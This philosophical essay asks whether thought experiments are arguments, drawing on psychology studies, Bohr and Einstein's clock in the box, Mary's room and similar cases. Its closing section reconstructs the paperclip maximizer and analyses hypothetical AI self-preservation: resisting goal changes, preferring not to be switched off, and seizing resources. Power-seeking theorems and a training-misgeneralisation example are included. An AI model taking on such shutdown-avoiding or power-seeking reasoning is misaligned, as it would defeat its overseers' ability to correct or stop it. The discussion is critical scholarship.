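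This result suggests that people form a belief by going through something like the stages of a real rotation, which is not how most people would describe following an argument. But an argument can also have more steps when the angle is larger. By the early 1980s, a computer program could compare drawings of this kind using a number of operations that rose in proportion to the angle. Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way* explains that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that the mind stores all information in an abstract code similar to a language, even when it feels visual. If Pylyshyn was right, mental rotation may be closer to inference than it seems to the person doing it.

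Schwartz and Black (1999), in *Inferences through imagined actions*, provide stronger evidence against 1b. In five experiments, they asked people to imagine two glasses of equal height but different widths, filled with water to the same level, and asked whether the water would start to spill at the same angle. People who answered directly were usually wrong. But when they shut their eyes and acted out tilting each glass until they imagined the water at the rim, they correctly turned the narrow glass farther. Kubricht, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Simulation Predicts Human Performance on Viscous Fluid-Pouring Problem*, put the figures at 34 per cent for answering the explicit question correctly and 95 per cent for tilting the narrow glass farther.

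One can also find the answer by argument. As a glass tilts, the water's surface stays level, so relative to the glass it pivots around its own centre. In a glass of width D tilted through an angle θ, the water climbs the lower side by (D/2) × tan θ. If the gap between the original water level and the rim is g, the water reaches the rim when

tan θ = 2g / D

as long as it still covers the bottom of the glass. A half-full glass that is 10 centimetres tall and 10 across spills at 45 degrees, and one that is only 5 across spills at about 63.

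So a reconstruction exists, as thesis 1a requires. But most people get the answer wrong when they try to reason it out, so it is hard to believe that 95 per cent of them carried out this argument, or any other, with their eyes closed. On this task, 1b looks false unless "argument" is broad enough to include imagined hand movements. The experiments don't entirely support Gendler either. Schwartz and Black found that imagined actions differed from visual imagery as well as from explicit inference, so people may have relied on the feel of tilting a glass rather than on a mental picture of it. The bicycle in the living room is the closest of Gendler's examples to this.

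The result also bears on justification, because imagining the action was much more reliable than answering the question directly. However, people counted as correct as long as they tilted the narrow glass farther, even if they got both angles wrong.

In a related experiment by Kubricht and colleagues, 152 students watched videos of a runny liquid and a thick one, then judged which of two partly filled containers would have to tilt farther before the liquid poured out. The students took into account both the thickness of the liquids and how full the containers were. A computer model that simulated the liquids many times, with small random errors in thickness and fullness, matched their answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. But a simple statistical model without any physics reached 0.949. The good fit therefore shows only that simulation could have produced the students' answers.

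### People who picture nothing

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report little or no voluntary mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. If people with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to require imagery, perhaps nobody needs imagery for those tasks.

Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, gave people with and without aphantasia two rotation tasks, one of which used block shapes like Shepard and Metzler's. Those with aphantasia were slower but more accurate. In both groups, response times rose linearly with the angle, so this pattern does not prove that someone is rotating a picture. Most people with ordinary imagery said they imagined the object turning, while those with aphantasia tended to use analytic strategies, such as checking features against logical criteria.

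This shows that people can reach the same answers without an image, which fits Norton's elimination thesis, and the analytic strategy they use sounds like an argument. But if only people with aphantasia usually work this way, most people form the belief differently, which counts against 1b.

One man, known as MX, seems to have used both methods. He suddenly lost the ability to imagine his wife's face or familiar places. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, ten people of similar age and occupation took longer to compare shapes as the angle between them grew, but MX's times hardly changed between 40 and 160 degrees. He was just as accurate, and said he compared the angles between the objects. Phillips (2025) points out in *Aphantasia reimagined* that when MX had to mentally rotate letters in a different experiment, his response times followed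 the usual pattern and his brain showed the same electrical sign of rotation as other people's.

Phillips, who has aphantasia himself, thinks people with the condition lack visual-object imagery but usually keep spatial imagery. Visual-object imagery represents how things look, including their colour and brightness, and spatial imagery represents where things are and how they move. Some patients with brain damage have lost one kind and kept the other. There is good evidence that people with aphantasia lack visual-object imagery. Their pupils do not shrink when they try to imagine something bright, and frightening stories do not make them sweat, although frightening pictures do. But they may use spatial imagery to rotate shapes, which the standard questionnaire doesn't detect because it measures how vivid a person's images are. If so, their success at rotating shapes does not show that people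 can manage without any imagery.

*Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025) proposes a similar division. Video games and other engineered simulations calculate how objects move separately from drawing them on the screen, and the paper argues that the mind does the same. A person could then simulate a falling stone without picturing it. Speed, Mak and McRae found some evidence of such simulation in reading. Both people with aphantasia and people with ordinary imagery responded differently to a picture depending on whether it matched the colour a sentence implied. But neither group showed a similar effect for distance.

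Visual images can even hinder reasoning. *The Impact of Mental Images on Reasoning* reports that people with ordinary imagery reason more slowly about problems with visual content than about spatial ones, which confirms a finding from 2002. The results for people with aphantasia were inconclusive.

Norton calls visualisation "rhetorical window dressing", and these findings suggest that he is partly right. Colour and vividness seem to contribute little to most of these tasks, but a sense of how things are arranged and how they move may be essential. This fits Nersessian's account, which requires a model but not a picture. It fits less well with Gendler's description of quasi-observational beliefs, since someone without a mental image cannot inspect one. She could say that such a person uses a spatial model instead, but that would weaken the comparison with observation.

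### Mistaken physics

People's ideas about motion are often wrong. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of a curved tube lying flat. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing makes it turn, so it travels in a straight line. Many students drew a curve, as though the ball would keep turning as it had inside the tube.

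Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, gave 407 adults in Germany another of McCloskey's problems, in which a plane flying level drops a canister. The canister keeps the plane's forward speed as it falls, so it follows a forward curve. Only 31 per cent of the servers and bartenders drew the path correctly, compared with 42 per cent of the students and bus drivers. Galileo's thought experiment is also about falling bodies, so this result is a reason not to trust a belief about his stones that comes only from imagining them fall.

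Tenney and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether experience helps people judge the water level in a tilted glass. The surface stays horizontal, but many people draw it at a slant. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) had found that experienced waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people. They suggested that carrying full glasses teaches people to watch the liquid relative to the rim rather than the ground. Two years later another study found the opposite. Both studies had small samples. Tenney and colleagues used a much larger one and found no significant difference. Among the servers and bartenders, 59 per cent drew the line correctly, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

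About four in ten people who handle drinks for a living got the water level wrong, so having relevant experience doesn't guarantee that someone can use it when they need it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on what Mach called instinctive knowledge.

These errors are less clearly failures of simulation. The participants drew lines on paper, and people who draw or state a wrong answer may still do better when they imagine acting, as they did with the tilted glasses. Kubricht and colleagues mention that other researchers have found a similar contrast with falling objects. McCloskey blamed a mistaken theory of motion, in which a moving body carries an internal force that gradually runs out. If he was right, many of the students were reasoning from a false premise, which is the kind of error Norton's view explains best.

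Other experiments show more directly that simulation can go wrong. When people tilted real glasses with weighted bottoms, they stopped too early, apparently because the extra weight affected how they imagined the water moving. In a study described by Aronowitz and Lombrozo, people who imagined drawing a line to an ellipse tended to take it to the tip, but when they actually drew it, they preferred a shorter route.

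These errors matter for justification because Norton asks how anyone could know when to trust their imagination. Psychologists have begun to answer this question. People can apparently trust themselves to judge which of two ordinary glasses would spill first, but should be more careful if the glasses have weights in them. Knowing this is similar to knowing that eyesight gets worse in dim light. However, discovering such limits takes experiments, whereas Norton's argument for the reliability thesis requires a mark that readers can find in the text of the thought experiment.

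### Unstable judgements about philosophical cases

Thought experiments in philosophy usually ask readers to judge a case, not to predict what will happen in it. These judgements can depend on things that should make no difference. In one well-known case, Mr Truetemp is unaware that a device in his brain gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it. People are also more likely to approve of sacrificing one person for five if the question mentions saving the five than if it mentions killing the one.

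Training in philosophy does not seem to solve the problem. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

Not every finding of this kind has held up. In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people of East Asian and Western background judged some cases about knowledge differently. Later researchers, including Hamid Seyedsayamdost in 2015, repeated the work and did not find the difference. Their failure to confirm an effect of culture is not evidence against effects of order, which are a separate matter.

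These studies bear on whether such judgements are justified, but they don't show whether people reach them by inference. The order in which someone reads two stories has nothing to do with whether Mr Truetemp knows the temperature, so a judgement that changes with the order is poor evidence either way. The studies also give us no reason to replace the cases with general arguments, because people's judgements about the general principles that would serve as premises shifted as well.

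### Why 1a could survive the loss of 1b

If psychologists proved that nobody draws an inference when imagining Stevin's chain, thesis 1b would be false. Thesis 1a could still be true, because it concerns what justifies the belief, not how anyone reaches it. Similarly, a bookkeeper may sense that a total is wrong before adding up the figures, but the addition still shows whether it is.

Norton has four replies to the claim that thought experiments contain an ingredient that arguments lack. He can deny that thought experiments contain it, or say that arguments can contain it too, that it is irrelevant to justification, or that nobody can rely on it. Laboratory studies can disprove the first reply, and they can help to test the fourth by measuring how often people are right. The second and third depend on what counts as an argument and what counts as a justification.

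The tilted glasses show what a real challenge to 1a would look like. People who imagined tilting them nearly always gave the right answer, and their belief seems justified. The argument from tan θ = 2g / D can't explain why, because most of these people had never thought of it. Norton could offer a different reconstruction: "When I imagine tilting a glass, I can usually tell when it would spill; I had to tilt the narrow one farther; so the narrow one spills later." Its first premise comes from experience, so an empiricist can accept it. But the second premise is about what happened when the person imagined tilting the glasses, so this argument relies on the imagining and cannot replace it.

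Aronowitz and Lombrozo would also object to the first premise. They think it is too demanding to expect people who simulate something to know what makes their simulation reliable. If people can be justified without knowing this, 1a is wrong about them, even though somebody else could write out a good argument for what they believe. If justification requires reasons the person has, these people had a reliable habit and a true belief but no justification until they thought about their record with glasses. More experiments would not decide between these two views, because people on both sides can agree about how the belief arose and how often such beliefs are true.

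## When two sides draw opposite conclusions from one thought experiment

Nearly everyone who pictures Stevin's chain agrees that it will stay still, but other thought experiments divide people. Norton's contradictory pairs involve two different stories, but sometimes both sides start from the same story and disagree about the result. This is hard to explain if a thought experiment is an argument.

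### The clock in the box

At the 1930 Solvay physics conference in Brussels, Einstein described an imaginary device to Niels Bohr. As Bohr later told it, Einstein wanted to refute Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a part of quantum mechanics. One form of the principle limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's energy and the time of its release. The product of the two uncertainties, ΔE and Δt, cannot be smaller than roughly Planck's constant, h.

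El Skaf (2021), in *Probing theoretical statements with thought experiments*, describes the device step by step. A box contains light and a clock, which briefly opens a shutter and lets out a single photon, or particle of light. Someone weighs the box before and after. The lost mass gives the photon's energy, because E = mc², and the clock gives the time when it left. Nothing seems to limit the precision of either measurement, so the principle appears to be false.

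Bohr had no good answer that day, but he had one the next. He asked how anyone would weigh the box, and imagined it hanging from a spring, with a pointer to show its height on a scale. His calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Reading the pointer to within a distance Δq leaves the box's momentum uncertain by at least about h/Δq. (Uncertainty principle for position and momentum)
2. To detect a change of mass Δm, this uncertainty must be smaller than the momentum that gravity gives to Δm during the weighing. If the weighing takes a time T, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then h/Δq < T × g × Δm.
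3. Clocks run at different rates at different heights. (General relativity, Einstein's own theory of gravity) If the clock's height is uncertain by Δq, its reading after a time T is uncertain by Δt = T × g × Δq / c².
4. From steps 2 and 3, Δt > h / (Δm × c²). Since Δm × c² is the uncertainty in the energy, ΔE × Δt > h.

Bohr replied that the more precisely someone weighs the box, the less they know about when the photon left. Einstein accepted this, but physicists have since argued about whether the reply works. De la Torre, Daleo and García-Mata called it wrong, and Hnizdo criticised their analysis. El Skaf is convinced by the historian Don Howard's case that Einstein was trying to show that quantum mechanics is incomplete and never meant to refute the uncertainty principle.

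Bishop (1999), in *Why Thought Experiments Are Not Arguments*, took the story as Bohr told it and argued that Einstein and Bohr discussed one thought experiment but gave two arguments, so the thought experiment cannot be the arguments. If they had given the same argument, Bohr would have answered Einstein by repeating Einstein's own argument, and Einstein would have given it up on hearing it again. If there had been two thought experiments, Einstein could have accused Bohr of changing the subject, but he did not.

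Norton replies that there were two similar but not identical thought experiments, each with its own argument, and that the arguments were similar too. Einstein's thought experiment took place in the space and time of classical physics, and Bohr's in those of relativity. If we ignore this difference and count them as one thought experiment, we can count the arguments as one in the same way. Rowbottom, in *Intuitions in Science*, explains that Einstein had no reason to complain, because Einstein's thought experiment tacitly assumed that his own theory of space and time was wrong. Bohr's reply was relevant because it pointed out this false premise.

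The two men therefore gave rival arguments about the same question, whether this device could beat the uncertainty principle. But Norton's suggestion that we could also merge the arguments is less convincing. If we leave out the premises about how clocks behave, neither conclusion follows, and only a description of a box and a question about it remain. It seems more natural to call that shared description the thought experiment. This doesn't affect thesis 1a, which is about justification. Einstein's conclusion was unjustified because it depended on a false premise, and writing out the argument shows which one.

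The episode also bears on the elimination thesis. The philosopher Karl Popper thought it strange that Bohr needed a theory of gravity to defend quantum mechanics, because this seemed to imply that quantum mechanics contradicts Newton's theory of gravity. Sheldon Krimsky answered that the two theories conflict only when someone applies both to a particular apparatus. El Skaf concludes that a reconstruction cannot always leave out the experimental details, since without the box on its spring there may be no contradiction to derive. Norton can agree, since he claims only that irrelevant particulars can be removed. An argument can state the relevant details in general terms, by referring to any clock that moves in a gravitational field while someone weighs it.

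### One chain, several arguments

Rowbottom accepts Norton's reply about Bohr but thinks Stevin's chain shows that Bishop was right anyway. Mach starts with the closed loop and cuts away the hanging part. Brown starts with a chain lying over the top of the prism and closes the loop by adding links underneath. Norton takes as a premise that perpetual motion is impossible. Rowbottom himself did not think about perpetual motion, because his experience of similar things had convinced him that the loop would stay still. He also points out how much Norton takes for granted, for example that the moving balls would not warm up and melt. These are different arguments, yet Mach, Brown and Norton all present theirs as Stevin's thought experiment.

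Rowbottom therefore calls thought experiments "argument pumps". In his view, a thought experiment is an experiment on a hypothetical state of affairs, from which people can draw many arguments. He thinks real experiments are argument pumps too. For example, two uncharged plates placed very close together in a vacuum attract each other. Both sides accept this result, but some people take it to show that "virtual" photons exist, while Rowbottom regards virtual photons as a mere aid to calculation.

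This fits the way people talk about thought experiments better than Norton's claim that they are arguments. But it does little to weaken Norton's position, because Rowbottom agrees that the good arguments people draw from a thought experiment can get their premises from experience. *Suppositions In Argumentative Discussions* (2014) offers a similar compromise. One person in a discussion proposes a supposition, the other accepts it for the sake of argument, and the first then uses it. "Let's suppose there is a box with a clock in it" asserts nothing, so it can't be a premise. The premises come later and have the form "If there were such a box, this would happen". On this view, a thought experiment includes more than an argument, but only the argument supports the thought experiment's conclusion.

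### Disputing what would happen

The same paper applies this analysis to a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in the 1980s against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from a black-and-white screen. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument, slightly simplified, is:

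1. When Mary leaves the room, she learns something new about the world.
2. If physicalism were true, she would learn nothing new, because she already had all the physical information.
3. So physicalism is false.

A physicalist can reject either premise. David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something when she sees red, but he thought she gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than new information. Daniel Dennett denied that she would learn anything. In his version, her captors test her with a bright blue banana, and she complains that they are trying to trick her, since bananas are yellow. She knows everything physical about colour vision, including how blue things affect her nervous system, so she can recognise the effect. Dennett thinks readers find Jackson's version convincing because they imagine someone who knows a lot about colour rather than someone who knows everything physical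 about it.

Brown calls Dennett's story a counter thought experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he means one that disputes what happens in the imagined case rather than the premises or conclusion of an argument. Norton could reply that "Mary learns something new" is a premise, so Dennett is attacking a premise. Both descriptions seem right, since Dennett attacks premise 1 by telling a version of the story in which it is false and inviting readers to find that version just as believable. He only has to make readers less sure that Mary learns something new, not persuade them that physicalism is true. The encyclopedia notes that people resist Dennett's conclusion more than Jackson's.

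People can also agree about what happens and disagree about why, as with Newton's bucket. The bucket hangs from a twisted rope. When it begins to spin, the water inside is still and its surface is flat. Gradually the water turns with the bucket, and its surface becomes hollow. Motion relative to the bucket can't cause the hollow, since the surface was flat when that motion was greatest. Newton therefore explained the hollow by the water's rotation relative to absolute space, while Mach replied that the water is also rotating relative to the Earth and the stars.

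Nobody can choose between these explanations by watching an ordinary bucket, because the stars are always there. *Thought Experiments and the Belief in Phenomena* (McAllister, 2004) describes a version in which the bucket turns in an otherwise empty universe. On Newton's view the surface would still become hollow, but on the view people usually attribute to Mach it would stay flat, because the water would have nothing to rotate relative to. Mach himself was more cautious, and wrote that nobody could say how the experiment would turn out if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick. This is also a counter thought experiment, but a modest one, since Mach only had to show that Newton was not entitled to be sure. His caution seems sensible, because nobody has experience of an empty universe or a bucket that size.

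### Turning the knobs

In 1980 Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that produces a confident judgement without a careful argument to support it. He first used the term as a criticism, though he later said some intuition pumps are excellent. With Douglas Hofstadter, he recommended treating the details of a story as knobs and turning one at a time to see whether your judgement changes. If your judgement changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, you have a reason to distrust that judgement.

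We can try this on Thomson's violinist, where most people judge that you may disconnect yourself. The judgement stays the same if the unconscious patient is a plumber, so the violin is one of Norton's irrelevant particulars. If the patient needs your body for only an hour, many people will say you ought to stay. Thomson agreed, though she denied that the violinist would have a right to the hour. If you had volunteered instead of being kidnapped, many people would be less sure that you may leave. Critics have used this to argue that the story applies at most to pregnancies that result from rape.

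The kidnapping affects people's judgement, so a reconstruction should mention it. But this test can't show whether a detail ought to matter. Someone who thinks that consent makes no difference to the right to life will see the change in judgement as a mistake, while someone else will see it as a discovery about that right. The order in which people consider the variations may also affect their answers, as it does with other philosophical cases.

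### Who accepts the result as evidence

People who disagree about Mary or the violinist usually still expect to learn something from imagined cases. But McAllister argues that a thought experiment is evidence only for those who believe that stable, universal patterns underlie events, that accidents partly hide these patterns, and that science aims to uncover them. Galileo, who believed this, polished his bronze balls and smoothed the groove they rolled down so that accidents would interfere less. McAllister thinks Galileo turned to thought experiments when polishing was not enough, and that they continue the process until the apparatus has been "polished and smoothed out of existence".

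Aristotelians wanted to describe natural events as they occur, accidents included. They mostly answered Galileo's falling stones with reports of real falls in which the heavier body landed first. When Galileo imagined dropping a stone from the mast of a moving ship, they cited testimony that such stones had fallen overboard. McAllister finds the same division among historians today. A military historian may ask what a general would have done with better information, but art historians seldom ask such questions, because they study unique works and events.

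Norton answers that a science only has to accept counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would happen if things were different, and that any science that looks for laws or regularities does so. Even Aristotle imagined adding a weight many times the Earth's to one side of the Earth, and worked out how everything would move. So Aristotelians may have rejected Galileo's thought experiments, but they had no objection to thought experiments in general. McAllister classifies most such passages in Aristotle as reasoning from hypothesis and analogy. But Norton thinks people reason from a hypothesis when they do a thought experiment, so this classification hardly helps McAllister against him.

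Norton is right about thought experiments in general, but someone who accepts counterfactual reasoning can still reject the result of a particular case if they disagree about which details to ignore. An Aristotelian who refuses to ignore the air, for example, rejects one of Galileo's premises. If we add McAllister's background assumptions to the reconstructed argument as tacit premises, his disagreement with Norton becomes much smaller. McAllister's account also fits only part of Galileo's reasoning, because Simplicio can notice that two things he has already granted contradict each other without believing in hidden patterns.

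### Changing a mind and giving it a reason

Even people who share all the relevant beliefs may disagree about which to give up. In *On the Very Idea of a Thought Experiment*, Goffi and Roux (2011) use an example from Nicholas Rescher. When asked whether this rubber band would conduct electricity if it were made of copper, nearly everyone says yes. They could have kept the belief that this band does not conduct electricity and given up the belief that copper does, but they would rather give up a belief about one band than a general law. Goffi and Roux think a thought experiment convinces people only if they share the relevant beliefs and rank them in the same way. This describes how readers choose to blame Aristotle's assumption (step A), though Goffi and Roux don't try to explain why readers rank their beliefs as they do.

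Even the belief behind Stevin's chain, that perpetual motion is impossible, has not always been common. Goffi and Roux point out that people in the late Middle Ages drew up many plans for perpetual motion machines, and that engineers and scientists began to treat them as impossible only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A medieval inventor might have seen Stevin's loop as a promising design, which is a difficulty for Mach's appeal to instinctive knowledge.

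The theories of Norton, Gendler and Brown imply different things about what a story can do when two people share few premises. On Norton's view, the story can only help them find the premise they disagree about. In the violinist case, that premise might be "A right to life includes a right to whatever one needs to stay alive". Someone who still accepts this premise after seeing it written out has no reason to change their mind about abortion. Finding the premise is still useful because people often misjudge where they disagree, including in disputes over stories about AI.

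On Gendler's view, a story can also lead someone to accept part of a claim they would reject in general form. A person might reject the statement "Nobody has a right to use another person's body to stay alive" if they read it in an essay, because they could see where it was leading. The same person might hear about the violinist and judge at once that the kidnapped patient may leave. They can still choose how far to generalise, and may decide that the judgement holds only for people who were kidnapped.

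If Brown is right that people can sometimes perceive a law of nature, one side may see a law that the other misses but have no agreed way to show it. Each side can only ask the other to look again, and both can do so with equal confidence. This would be a poor way to settle a disagreement even if one side really had perceived a law.

A story can also change someone's mind without giving them a good reason to change it. Norton grants that the picturesque form of thought experiments gives them "special rhetorical powers", and the rod and slot persuades many people of something false. Goffi and Roux call a thought experiment successful if it convinces people, even if its conclusion is false. Gendler therefore has to show both that hearing about a particular case changes people's minds and that their judgement about the case is likely to be true. The second is easier to show for stones on a string,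 which people can test, than for a violinist or for Mary.

Bohr changed Einstein's mind and gave him a reason to change it, by pointing to a premise that Einstein already had good grounds to reject. Jackson, by contrast, eventually became a physicalist and gave up the conclusion of his own thought experiment. He still found it intuitive that Mary learns something new, but he no longer thought this was a good reason to reject physicalism.

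## The paperclip maximizer written out as an argument

People who argue about the paperclip maximizer often dispute different parts of it. One person doubts that a very intelligent machine would care only about paperclips. Another accepts that it would, but doubts that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Norton's method of rewriting a thought experiment as an argument separates these doubts by tying each to a different premise.

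The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the story well known, tells it in only a few sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such an intellect need not have human motives. Its only goal could be "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

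*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site AI Alignment Forum, tells the story at more length. According to the entry, the story shows that even an AI designed "competently and without malice" could destroy humanity.

### A goal people gave and a goal nobody chose

Many readers think the story is about people who tell an AI to make paperclips. Specialists call this an outer alignment failure, because people gave the AI the wrong goal. But according to a historical note in the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has said the story was meant to illustrate an inner alignment failure, where people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to us. The entry now describes tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, which nobody would ask for. Its revision history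 on LessWrong, a related discussion site, shows that editors first credited the story to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky alone. Bostrom's text fits either reading, since he doesn't say whether the programmers wanted any paperclips.

The two readings need different arguments. In the given-goal version, we suppose that people tell a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible:

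1. A very capable AI could have this as its only final goal.
2. It would pursue the goal without limit and never decide that it had made enough.
3. More resources, and staying switched on, would help it make more paperclips.
4. It could overcome anyone who tried to stop it.
5. Its goal gives no weight to human welfare.
6. So it would take the resources that people need to live, and people would die out.

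In the unchosen-goal version, we suppose that people train a very capable AI to do something useful, but it ends up with a different goal:

1. A very capable AI could have almost any final goal, including a worthless one.
2. It would pursue its goal without limit, whatever the goal was.
3. For most goals, more resources and staying switched on would be useful.
4. It could overcome anyone who tried to stop it.
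5. Most of the goals it might end up with give no weight to human welfare.
6. So it would probably take the resources that people need to live, and people would die out.

Premises 3 and 5 are nearly trivial in the given-goal version, because we know the goal and we know that steel is useful for making paperclips. In the unchosen-goal version nobody knows the goal, so both premises have to hold for most goals.

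Bostrom states premise 1, and his phrase "as many paperclips as possible" covers premise 2. He offers premise 4 elsewhere in the paper, as a plausible guess about the first superintelligence. He states only one part of premise 3, that the AI would resist changes to its goal. He assumes that it would use the Earth's matter and that its goal would leave people out. The AI Alignment Forum's entry states both assumptions. It says that maximizing paperclips implies taking control of all matter and energy within reach and avoiding being switched off, and that human life, learning and joy "are not specified as goals".

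Both arguments show only what would happen if the supposition were true. They support the claim that a very capable AI could have a worthless goal and destroy us in pursuing it. The claim that an AI people actually build will probably do this needs a further premise about how real AI systems get their goals. In 2003, Bostrom carefully described the paperclip disaster as something that could happen. The Alignment Forum entry, however, concludes that a very capable AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent will be "almost as dangerous as if it were designed to be malevolent". The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend premise 1 as a mere theoretical possibility and then use it as though it made hostile AI likely.

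### Whether a very capable AI could have any goal

Premise 1 is known as the orthogonality thesis. The main reason to believe it is that skill at finding ways to reach a goal can serve any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves would search for losing ones just as well if its programmers reversed the scoring.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Premise 1 is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But an AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see what else matters. They compare a foot soldier, who only has to carry out orders well, with a general, who must decide which battles are worth fighting. They see no reason why an AI with the general's kind of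 intelligence could not also reflect on its goals and give up a silly one.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it must be able to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. But it must never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third.

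A defender can reply that the program might have the third thought without acting on it. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. An agent judges its options by its current goals, and changing a goal usually makes that goal harder to achieve. So an AI that asked itself whether to keep making paperclips would answer by working out which choice led to more paperclips. Müller and Cannon respond that anyone who thinks an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation has to argue for this, since some philosophers, including Kant, have denied it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

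A simple case suggests that both sides are partly right. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent with random desires that can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly get the first prize. The agent also cares about whether its desires have changed, so there are three possible results: either prize with the old desires, or the first prize with the new ones. If each result is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the agent will keep its desires with a probability of 2/3, which is more likely than not but far from certain.

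The given-goal version requires only that such an AI be possible, and Müller and Cannon have not shown that it is impossible. People can reflect on their goals, yet some very clever people have kept terrible ones. The objection is stronger against the likelihood claim, because it gives a reason to expect that some highly capable systems would revise bad goals.

The likelihood claim also depends on training. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site to a book about superintelligence, holds that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. Researchers have seen this on a small scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to value the keys too. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored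 the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. We can add that valuing keys is still closely related to the task. The example shows that training can miss its target, but not that it can miss by as much as the story requires.

### Pursuing a goal without limit

In the given-goal version, premise 2 is part of the description of the case, since an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always make another. In the unchosen-goal version, premise 2 is a strong claim about how AI systems work. Bostrom doubts that humans have a single top goal, because our drives and ideals compete. He recommended building a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal, so that if it started out friendly it would stay friendly. The AI in the story therefore has a design Bostrom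 recommended, and AIs with other designs might not be single-minded.

Even an agent with one goal may have no use for unlimited resources. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or take over the world's factories would delay the milk. An agent with several goals has another reason to hold back. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

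A defender can answer that an AI might pursue even a limited goal without limit. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might build ever better instruments to check its count. This would happen only if the AI gave no weight to the time and resources that checking takes, or to anything else it could do instead. The reply therefore depends again on the assumption that the AI cares about nothing else.

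### Resources and staying switched on

The third premise is the one that people have turned into mathematics. Resources and staying switched on are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any other goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a fixed set of states, each with a reward. The possible moves stay the same, but the rewards can vary, and the agent always acts to get the most reward. Being switched off is a state it can never leave.

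A small case shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that switching off leads to one lasting outcome, while an agent that stays on can settle in any one of three others. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We draw a reward for each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on:

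P(the agent prefers to stay on) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4

If staying on left 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99 per cent.

We can get the same result by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Switching off gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more general results. When they write that most goals favour an option, they mean that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as count against it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, although most of these functions are unrelated to the game's score.

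They define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging, across many possible goals, the best reward the agent could get. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better one.

### How the answer depends on drawing the goals

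The probability of 3/4 depends on several choices that the story does not settle. Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer the first of any two options as the second. So the agent is as likely to prefer switching off as to prefer staying on and settling in one particular outcome. It is more likely to prefer staying on only because it can then choose among three such outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, staying on would be worth the average of the three rewards. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is equally likely to be above or below the reward for switching off, so the probability falls to 1/2.

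Thorstad reverses the result by having the agent enter Dreamland instead of switching off. Dreamland is a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has five states with independent rewards, eight outcomes are possible and only three require staying on, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on is 3/8.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could solve the shutdown problem by offering agents Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, but then its rewards are not independent, and we can no longer predict its choice by counting states.

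Training can matter even more. Suppose training makes nine agents out of ten prefer to switch off when asked, and the tenth has random rewards. The probability that an agent prefers to stay on is then a tenth of 3/4, or 7.5%.

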